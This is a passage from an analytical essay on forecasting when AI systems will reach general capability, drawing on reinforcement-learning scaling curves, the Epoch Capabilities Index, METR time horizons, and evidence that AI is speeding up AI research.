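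In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made an even smaller change, fixing only the first two tokens of a model's answer and letting it write the rest. When the answers of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model had to begin with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 per cent. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75 per cent.

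The opening works because "Okay" began 83 per cent of the artificial reasoning examples used in mid-training. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of the training text and repeated the mid-training. When made to begin with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 2.4 per cent for a model trained on the unedited text.

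If two tokens can change a score by 36 points, a raw checkpoint's failure is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. The best opening also varies between models, so using the same one for all would favour some over others. Wang and colleagues chose their opening by trying 20 likely ones on 30 problems and keeping the one that made the model's repeated answers agree most. This requires no answer key, and a researcher could repeat it at every checkpoint.

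### Extrapolating a reinforcement learning run

Reinforcement learning has its own learning curve, which forecasters can extend. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed the formula

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

where *R* is the share of answers that are correct after an amount of computation *C*, and *R*₀ is the share at the start. *A* is the ceiling, the score that the run would approach if it continued forever. *C*ₘ is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises.

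They trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and fitted the curve as follows:

1. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and tested the model on them every 100 steps, with 16 answers per problem.
2. They ignored the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise quickly and less predictably. (A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one processor.)
3. They tried many combinations of *A* and *C*ₘ, found the best *B* for each, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.
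4. They extended the curve and continued the run to check it.

A fit to the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645 and a *B* of 1.70. The run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours and stayed close to the predicted curve, and a new fit to the whole run put the ceiling at 0.655. The ceilings of three shorter runs of the same method varied by up to 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues use an error margin of 0.02. The choice of formula mattered because a power law, the usual curve for pretraining, predicted from the same early data that the model would eventually get everything right.

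With a *B* of 1.70, the model makes half its gain by *C*ₘ, 76 per cent by twice *C*ₘ and 91 per cent by four times *C*ₘ. The flattening makes it much harder to predict when a model will pass a milestone than what it will finally score. Suppose that a run starts at 0.20 and the pass mark is 0.60. The predicted crossing is at

| Ceiling *A* | Computation needed to reach 0.60 |
|---|---|
| 0.665 | 2.9 × *C*ₘ |
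| 0.645 | 3.6 × *C*ₘ |
| 0.625 | 5.1 × *C*ₘ |

These figures keep *B* and *C*ₘ fixed. An error of 0.02 in the ceiling can therefore delay the milestone by about 40 per cent. If the pass mark were 0.65, the forecaster couldn't say whether the run would ever reach it.

Later tests have been less favourable. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted the curve to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. They also fitted a straight line, in which each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. The curve and the line both fitted the early data almost perfectly (average R² above 0.99). After step 200, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included programming levelled off, as the curve with a ceiling predicted. Forecasts were reliable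 for mathematics tests but much less so for programming and planning.

The early part of a run may contain too little information to estimate the ceiling. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained language models to play chess and found that most of their reinforcement learning runs ended well before the curve flattened, so they fitted a straight line.

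Another formula fits well too. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that the error rate fell in a straight line against computation when both were plotted on logarithmic scales. Using models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, they accurately predicted how efficiently a 72-billion-weight model would learn. If their line continued indefinitely, errors would approach zero, whereas Khatri and colleagues' model would still fail about a third of its problems. A close fit to the available data therefore doesn't show which hard milestones are out of reach.

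All these curves describe average scores on fairly familiar problems. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics helped only slightly with programming and science, and that larger models got worse at a logic puzzle. Forecasting mathematics scores well is therefore not enough to forecast general ability.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that a model already has, careful tests of pretraining checkpoints should be able to find those abilities, but the tests may find no sign of any that reinforcement learning creates.

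The usual test gives the original model many attempts. Pass@*k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. In 2025, Yue and co-authors reported that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models on one attempt, but that the original models solved more when both had enough attempts. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern with 1,024 attempts on most of their mathematics tests. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

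Wang and colleagues' results also support the view that the ability was present before reinforcement learning. This training raised the probability that Olmo 3 would open with "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65, but changed the model's later choices much less.

But the opening explains less of the gain on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent of that gain. Using the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different tokens, about 4 per cent of the time, recovered 90.5 per cent. Making the original model favour its own most likely answers more strongly didn't help. So the original model could write nearly all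 of a good solution, except for a few decisions it would not have made by itself.

Other results suggest that training adds something new. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project in which about 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning produced solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent on BoxNet, a task that the original model rarely solved. They also found that 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. But 16 answers is a small sample, and a strategy that the original model used 5 per cent of the time would be missing from it 44 per cent of the time.

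*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in reinforcement learning but clear by the end. This is evidence that the model changed internally, though a new feature doesn't necessarily give it a new ability.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can build new chains of reasoning by improving steps the model can already do. The success rates of the steps multiply, as they do for long answers scored by exact match, so raising success per step from 50 to 95 per cent raises success on a ten-step problem from about 0.1 to 60 per cent. No single step is new, but the model has gone from failing to nearly passing a milestone that requires reliable performance.

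The answer also seems to depend on difficulty. On easy chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted correct moves into the model's top three from a starting probability below 5 per cent, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The training before reinforcement learning matters too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to pretraining checkpoints and found that the models solved more problems, whether given one attempt or 32. When they fine-tuned the models on worked solutions first, reinforcement learning improved only the one-attempt score.

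Even if reinforcement learning creates abilities, pretraining checkpoints may still help predict them. In Shen and colleagues' chess models, lower pretraining loss was associated with higher scores after reinforcement learning (absolute rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99). Loss predicted these scores better than it predicted scores before reinforcement learning. A smaller experiment with a mathematics model showed a similar pattern. Within each experiment, the models shared a design and a type of training text, so the relationship may not hold for models designed or trained differently.

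Pass@*k* is another useful sign. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with higher pass@*k* generally did better after reinforcement learning. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports that, among robot-control models with similar one-attempt scores, success over many attempts was the better predictor. This measure works only for questions that are hard to guess. On a four-option test, random guessing would find the right answer within 16 attempts 99 per cent of the time.

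The most direct check is to run reinforcement learning from several pretraining checkpoints. Bansal and colleagues did this with a billion-weight model. Starting from a checkpoint at only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised its score on school mathematics from about 2 to 18 per cent. Some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens produced no improvement, so each checkpoint needs more than one seed. Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning also affects the result. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning eventually collapsed when it started after either 1 or 16 passes of fine-tuning, so a single failed run doesn't show that the underlying model lacks potential.

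### When the recipe changes

Developers regularly change the training text, its order and the methods they use after pretraining. Any of these changes can make a curve based on earlier models misleading.

Even the order of the training text can favour some abilities over others. The ZGCM team trained two models on the same mixture for 10 billion tokens. The general text was in random order for one model and ordered from simple to complex vocabulary for the other, with code and mathematics mixed in separately. The second model predicted code and mathematics better but did slightly worse on three general tests. The team cautions that the code comparison was not closely matched, so the direction of the improvement in code is more reliable than its size.

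The choice of training text can matter more than model size. When Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to their original 50 billion, reinforcement learning produced much larger gains on difficult mathematics. Making the model four times as large raised its scores but not the gain from reinforcement learning. A curve based on model size would not have shown the improvement from the added text.

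Changes to reinforcement learning can affect both how fast a model improves and the ceiling its score approaches. Khatri and colleagues raised one method's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its progress at first but led to a higher final score, so a forecaster who compared the two versions early would have expected the wrong one to finish ahead.

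Reinforcement learning is also using more computation. Khatri and colleagues note that it used only 3.75 per cent as much as pretraining in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but that the amount grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3. An allowance for post-training based on one generation of models could therefore be much too small for the next.

After a change of recipe, a developer should choose some early, middle and late milestones from the old list and measure them again:

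- Test the new checkpoints both as they are and after the same brief fine-tuning, with the same number of passes.
- Record success with one attempt and with many, and search again for the best opening.
- Run enough reinforcement learning to estimate a new curve, including on tasks unlike the training problems.
- Test the finished system with fixed limits on reasoning, both with and without tools.

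The results should separate a change in timing from a change in order. In this invented example, the figures are billions of tokens read before a model passes each milestone:

| Milestone | Old recipe | New recipe X | New recipe Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a sentence | 200 | 100 | 180 |
| Solving an equation | 400 | 200 | 420 |
| Writing a short program | 800 | 400 | 150 |

Recipe X halves the time to reach each milestone, so the developer can keep the old order and rescale the dates. Recipe Y moves programming from last to first. If this happens in most seeds, with the same tests and pass marks, the old order no longer holds. A swap between two milestones that were always close together would be much weaker evidence of a changed order, since noise alone could cause it.

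The order may also hold among the pretraining checkpoints but not in the finished system, for example if reinforcement learning improved programming far more than translation. The developer would then need a separate order for finished systems. They could use earlier pretraining curves to help establish it only if they also knew how much later training had improved performance on each milestone.

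## Converting a position into a date

A forecaster who knows that an AI system has passed three milestones out of five has a position but no date. To get one, the forecaster also needs the distance to the last milestone, the rate at which systems are covering that distance, and a reason to expect the rate to hold. The arithmetic is easy:

time remaining = distance to the endpoint / rate of progress

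The forecaster could calculate both a distance and a rate, but still dated the magpies' development 15 weeks too early by using the crows' timetable. The reason for this error is hard to explain.

An ordered list of milestones supplies none of the three. Forecasters who want a date therefore turn to numerical measures of ability.

### Why one training run can't supply the rate

A training run lasts months. Many models will be trained in the years before general intelligence, most of them with new recipes, so the rate of progress has to be estimated by comparing one generation with the next.

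OpenAI's published figures show that its pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length. GPT-4 scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5.2 scores 153, a large gain that a clock based on pretraining would not have shown. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so the same clock would then have sped up. The loss comparison is a little uncertain because OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text.

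### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't track progress for long. Weak models all score near zero on it, and within a year or two strong models all score near 100 per cent. The research group Epoch AI gets around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model *m* has one ability number, *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α. The expected score is

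score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

This is the Rasch model with benchmarks in place of test items and a slope added. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15, a model at 140 would score 18 per cent, one at 160 would score 82 per cent and one at 174 would score 97 per cent. With a steeper slope, the same rise would happen over a shorter range of the scale.

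The index takes four steps:

1. Collect scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 of them, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because the overlap between models is what ties the benchmarks together.
2. Adjust all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.
3. Choose a zero and a unit. The formula depends only on the difference between *C* and *D*, so adding ten to every number changes no prediction. Doubling every number and halving the slopes doesn't either. The public index, as Globaia explains on its chart of the data, puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.
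4. Plot the record-setting models by release date and fit a line.

Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record score of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

We therefore have a rate and a starting point, but no endpoint, because nobody has established what score would correspond to general intelligence, or whether any score would. As an illustration, an endpoint of 200 would be 26 points away, slightly more than the 24 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. At 14 points a year, reaching it would take 1.9 years. Reaching 220 would take 3.3 years.

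| Points per year | Years to 200 | Years to 220 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the pace before April 2024) | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| 14 (the trend since September 2024) | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 16.4 (OpenAI's own version, since August 2025) | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 28 (twice the trend) | 0.9 | 1.6 |

The pace of about 8 points comes from Epoch AI, which warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. OpenAI's figure comes from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The last row is plausible because Claude Fable 5 scored 162 on its release in June 2026 and its successor scored 174 five months later, a pace of about 27 points a year. Two models are weak evidence for a rate, though, and Epoch AI's refits can move older scores by a few points.

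Raising the endpoint by 20 points would add about 1.4 years to the 1.9-year estimate, and so would a return to the old pace. Errors in the current score matter much less. Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals for recent leading models extend about three points either way, which is under three months of progress at the current trend.

### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with more familiar units. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Researchers first record how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, most of them in software. They then have the model attempt the same tasks. Finally, as Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*, they fit an S-shaped curve to its success rates and find the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. In symbols, the chance of success on a task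 that takes a person time *t* is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β)

where *H* is the horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, METR's results were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete about 26 per cent of eight-hour tasks. The hours measure the difficulty of the work for people, and a model may finish it in minutes.

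By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A possible endpoint is 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 6.2

At 3.6 months each, the doublings would take about 22 months, until around September 2028. At METR's original 2019 to 2025 trend of one doubling every seven months, they would take about 43 months, until the middle of 2030. The next table changes one input at a time.

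| Change to the estimate | Months until the endpoint |
|---|---|
| None (27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months, 50% success) | 22 |
| Doubling every seven months | 43 |
| Endpoint of 20,000 hours, or ten years' work | 34 |
| 80% success instead of 50%, with GPT-5's β | 31 |
| True horizon today 2.3 times shorter | 27 |
| True horizon today 2.3 times longer | 18 |

The estimated date depends most on the doubling time. A tenfold increase in the endpoint adds only a year, because it takes just over three more doublings.

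The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which examined what would happen if METR's human times were wrong. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by that factor. The doubling time stayed within 10 per cent of its original value in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, which could change the slope, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

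Measured human times are also scarcest for the long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

The basic estimates from the index and the horizon both fall in late 2028, but they shouldn't be treated as independent evidence for that date. The endpoints of 200 points and 2,000 hours are arbitrary, and the measures are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability number predicted the logarithm of its horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. If both measures share a bias towards certain kinds of task, comparing them won't reveal it.

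### What neither measure covers

Both measures depend heavily on tasks that a program can score, and neither tests physical work. Witkin cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. For example, the tasks don't involve other agents, and few have limited resources or penalties for mistakes.

METR has started to test judgement as well. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

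Company records allow a rough comparison in hours. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks unaided:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A system with a 27-hour horizon and GPT-5's β would complete about 86 per cent of three-hour tasks. Applying METR's curve to OpenAI's figures gives a horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which means it doubled about every five months. At that rate, going from 2.2 hours to a year-long task would take almost ten doublings, or about four years, compared with 22 months on METR's tasks.

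This estimate rests on two success rates for each month, and OpenAI's researchers may have assigned harder or easier work as the agents improved. But it suggests the choice of tasks can matter as much as the doubling time. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap when agents have to succeed 80 per cent of the time. He puts that horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also argues that the gap is growing. If so, subtracting a fixed number of doublings from the benchmark trend would not correct for it.

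### How trend forecasts have done

Forecasters have been extending such trends long enough to have a track record. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) made one of the forecasts that is easiest to check, predicting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which an AI agent fixes real software bugs.

One forecasting method first fits a straight line to the release dates and Elo ratings of leading models. These ratings come from users' votes between pairs of answers. The method then uses a fitted S-curve to convert a rating into a test score. In tests on older models and benchmarks, using only earlier data, its typical error for leading models was about 10 percentage points.

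For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues predicted 54 per cent for a simple agent and 87 per cent for one with the best available supporting software. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, which was among the best results at the time. This was six points below the higher forecast and within the method's usual error. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too cautious because it ignored models' growing use of computation while answering, but it was slightly too high for the best agents. The two forecasts were also 33 points apart, so a result between them was not a strict test of the method.

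*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, required a score of 85 per cent by the end of that August. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that the best score was 75. Another doubted that any model would keep up with the scenario's curve for the 80 per cent time horizon, which reached four hours at the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. On the version of METR's chart that Naam reproduces, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the scenario had projected.

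Forecasts based on the older, slower trends did worse. If the leading horizon had doubled every seven months, starting from GPT-5's in August 2025, it would have been about 11 hours in November 2026. METR reported 27 hours, although on a newer set of tasks. On the index, Claude 3 Opus led at the end of February 2024 with a score of 127. At the earlier pace of 8 points a year, the record would have reached 150 in early 2027. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, a year and a half sooner.

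The pace changed at about the time companies began training models to reason by reinforcement learning. A forecaster who had only the earlier trend line couldn't have known that a new training method would replace the one that produced it.

This is why a forecast needs to give a reason for the growth rate it assumes. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, gave one. Horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, and it predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of the computing budget. The argument is that a company can multiply a small budget many times over, but can't keep doing so once it is a large part of the total. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's figure for November, so the slowdown had not yet appeared. The argument could still prove right in 2027, and it at least gives forecasters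 something to watch, which is reinforcement learning's share of the computing budget.

### Whether ability has a unit

A more basic objection is that no scale of AI ability has a natural unit. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but there is no comparable reason to think that going from 150 to 160 on the index adds as much ability as going from 160 to 170.

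The spacing of the index comes from its formula, in which Ho and colleagues assume that every benchmark has an S-curve of the same basic shape, shifted and stretched. If the curves have different shapes, other spacings could fit the same scores and leave the models in nearly the same order. The time horizon is measured in hours, but an hour of human work isn't a unit of machine ability. Progress appears to accelerate sharply when plotted in hours, but the same results form a fairly straight line when plotted as the logarithm of hours. On this view, both measures are ordinal scales, with the same weakness as a list of milestones.

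A forecast needs a stable relation between the scale and some outcome, but the scale's units don't have to be equal. Suppose a score of 180 on the index separates models that can run a company's accounts from models that can't. To predict when a model will be able to do the accounts, a forecaster has to predict when one will score above 180. It doesn't matter whether the step from 170 to 180 represents a larger gain in ability than the step from 160 to 170. Squaring every score would give the same date, as long as the forecaster also squared the threshold and redrew the curve.

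Ho and colleagues provide some evidence of a stable relation. Their ability number predicted horizons better than most single benchmarks did, with an R² of 0.85 against a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. The relation they fitted was

horizon in minutes = *e*^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

on the paper's original scale, where GPT-5 is at about 2.65 and leading models gained 0.55 a year. A year's gain multiplies the horizon by about 7.6.

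The reply has two limits. First, the relation Ho and colleagues found is between two sets of checkable tasks, and the gap between benchmark horizons and those on OpenAI's own research tasks suggests that the relation to real work is looser and may be changing. Second, extrapolation depends on the scale. Squaring the scores turns a straight line into a curve, so a forecaster who fits a straight line to the squared scores will get a different date from one who fits it to the original scores. The two fits will nearly agree where the data are dense but may not twenty-six points beyond the last model, and the data can't be used to determine which scale should have the straight line.

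### When AI speeds up AI research

If the current trend breaks upwards, the most likely reason is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. METR investigated this at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including results for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October.

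METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the pace increased 1.9-fold (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the increase. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

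Outsiders can't fully check this result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The result also depends on the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the treatment of the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. For a forecast of the best AI anywhere, 1.4 is probably more relevant because, as Naam notes, some of Anthropic's public gains came from catching up with its rivals. METR cautions that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

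Large gains for individuals needn't mean large gains for a company. Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. But suppose that AI really did make half of the work of research 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged. The whole would speed up by a factor of only

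1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

The unchanged half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, would take up nearly all the remaining time, so further progress would depend on speeding up that half.

If AI does speed it up, the gains could compound. Suppose that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before: 3.6 months, then 3.24, then about 2.9. The 6.2 doublings to a year-long task would take 17 months instead of 22. Continuing the series, all future doublings together would take

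3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

so the horizon would become infinite in three years. No real process does that, so the pattern would have to stop at some point, but the formula can't show where. Nor would early data distinguish it from a steady trend. After two doublings, the compounding path would be ahead by only 11 days.

A single large jump in pace would be easier to notice. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a twofold speed-up in the index within two to three months. But this requires new scores, and outsiders only get scores for models that companies release, so companies may have been working at the faster pace for months before it appears in public results.

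METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it was not confident. The fitted trend of 14 points a year is therefore a reasonable middle case for the near future, with a serious chance of faster progress. The trend provides much less support for dates several years away, which depend on whether the gains compound or are limited by the parts of research that AI can't yet speed up.

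### What milestone order can add

The index and the horizon each summarise many results in one number, so a system can score high on either while lacking an important ability. A list of milestones can serve as a check on both, even if the order of some milestones is unreliable.

Learning from experience is a current example. Epoch AI built a test to see whether AI systems improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, and reported in July that they struggled to (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, had already said that a short timeline would require continuous learning, along with long, messy tasks that have no clear right answer. The essay defines AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95 per cent of economic activity. A system that could not retain what it learned from one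 day to the next might score 200 on the index and still not meet that definition.

If general intelligence requires several abilities, it arrives when the last of them does. If a trend reaches its endpoint in September 2028, that endpoint could mean general intelligence only if the missing abilities have also arrived by then. Otherwise, general intelligence arrives later. An ability that has barely improved across several generations of models is a reason to estimate a later date. If that ability starts to improve quickly, the reason weakens.

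Forecasters can also use the order to make a prediction that they can't get from the trend. Suppose that nobody can complete a year-long project without learning from mistakes along the way. If AI systems still can't learn like this, their horizon on realistic projects should stop growing somewhere short of 2,000 hours, whatever the trend indicates. If it passes 2,000 hours without this ability, year-long projects didn't depend on it, and forecasters should stop waiting for it.
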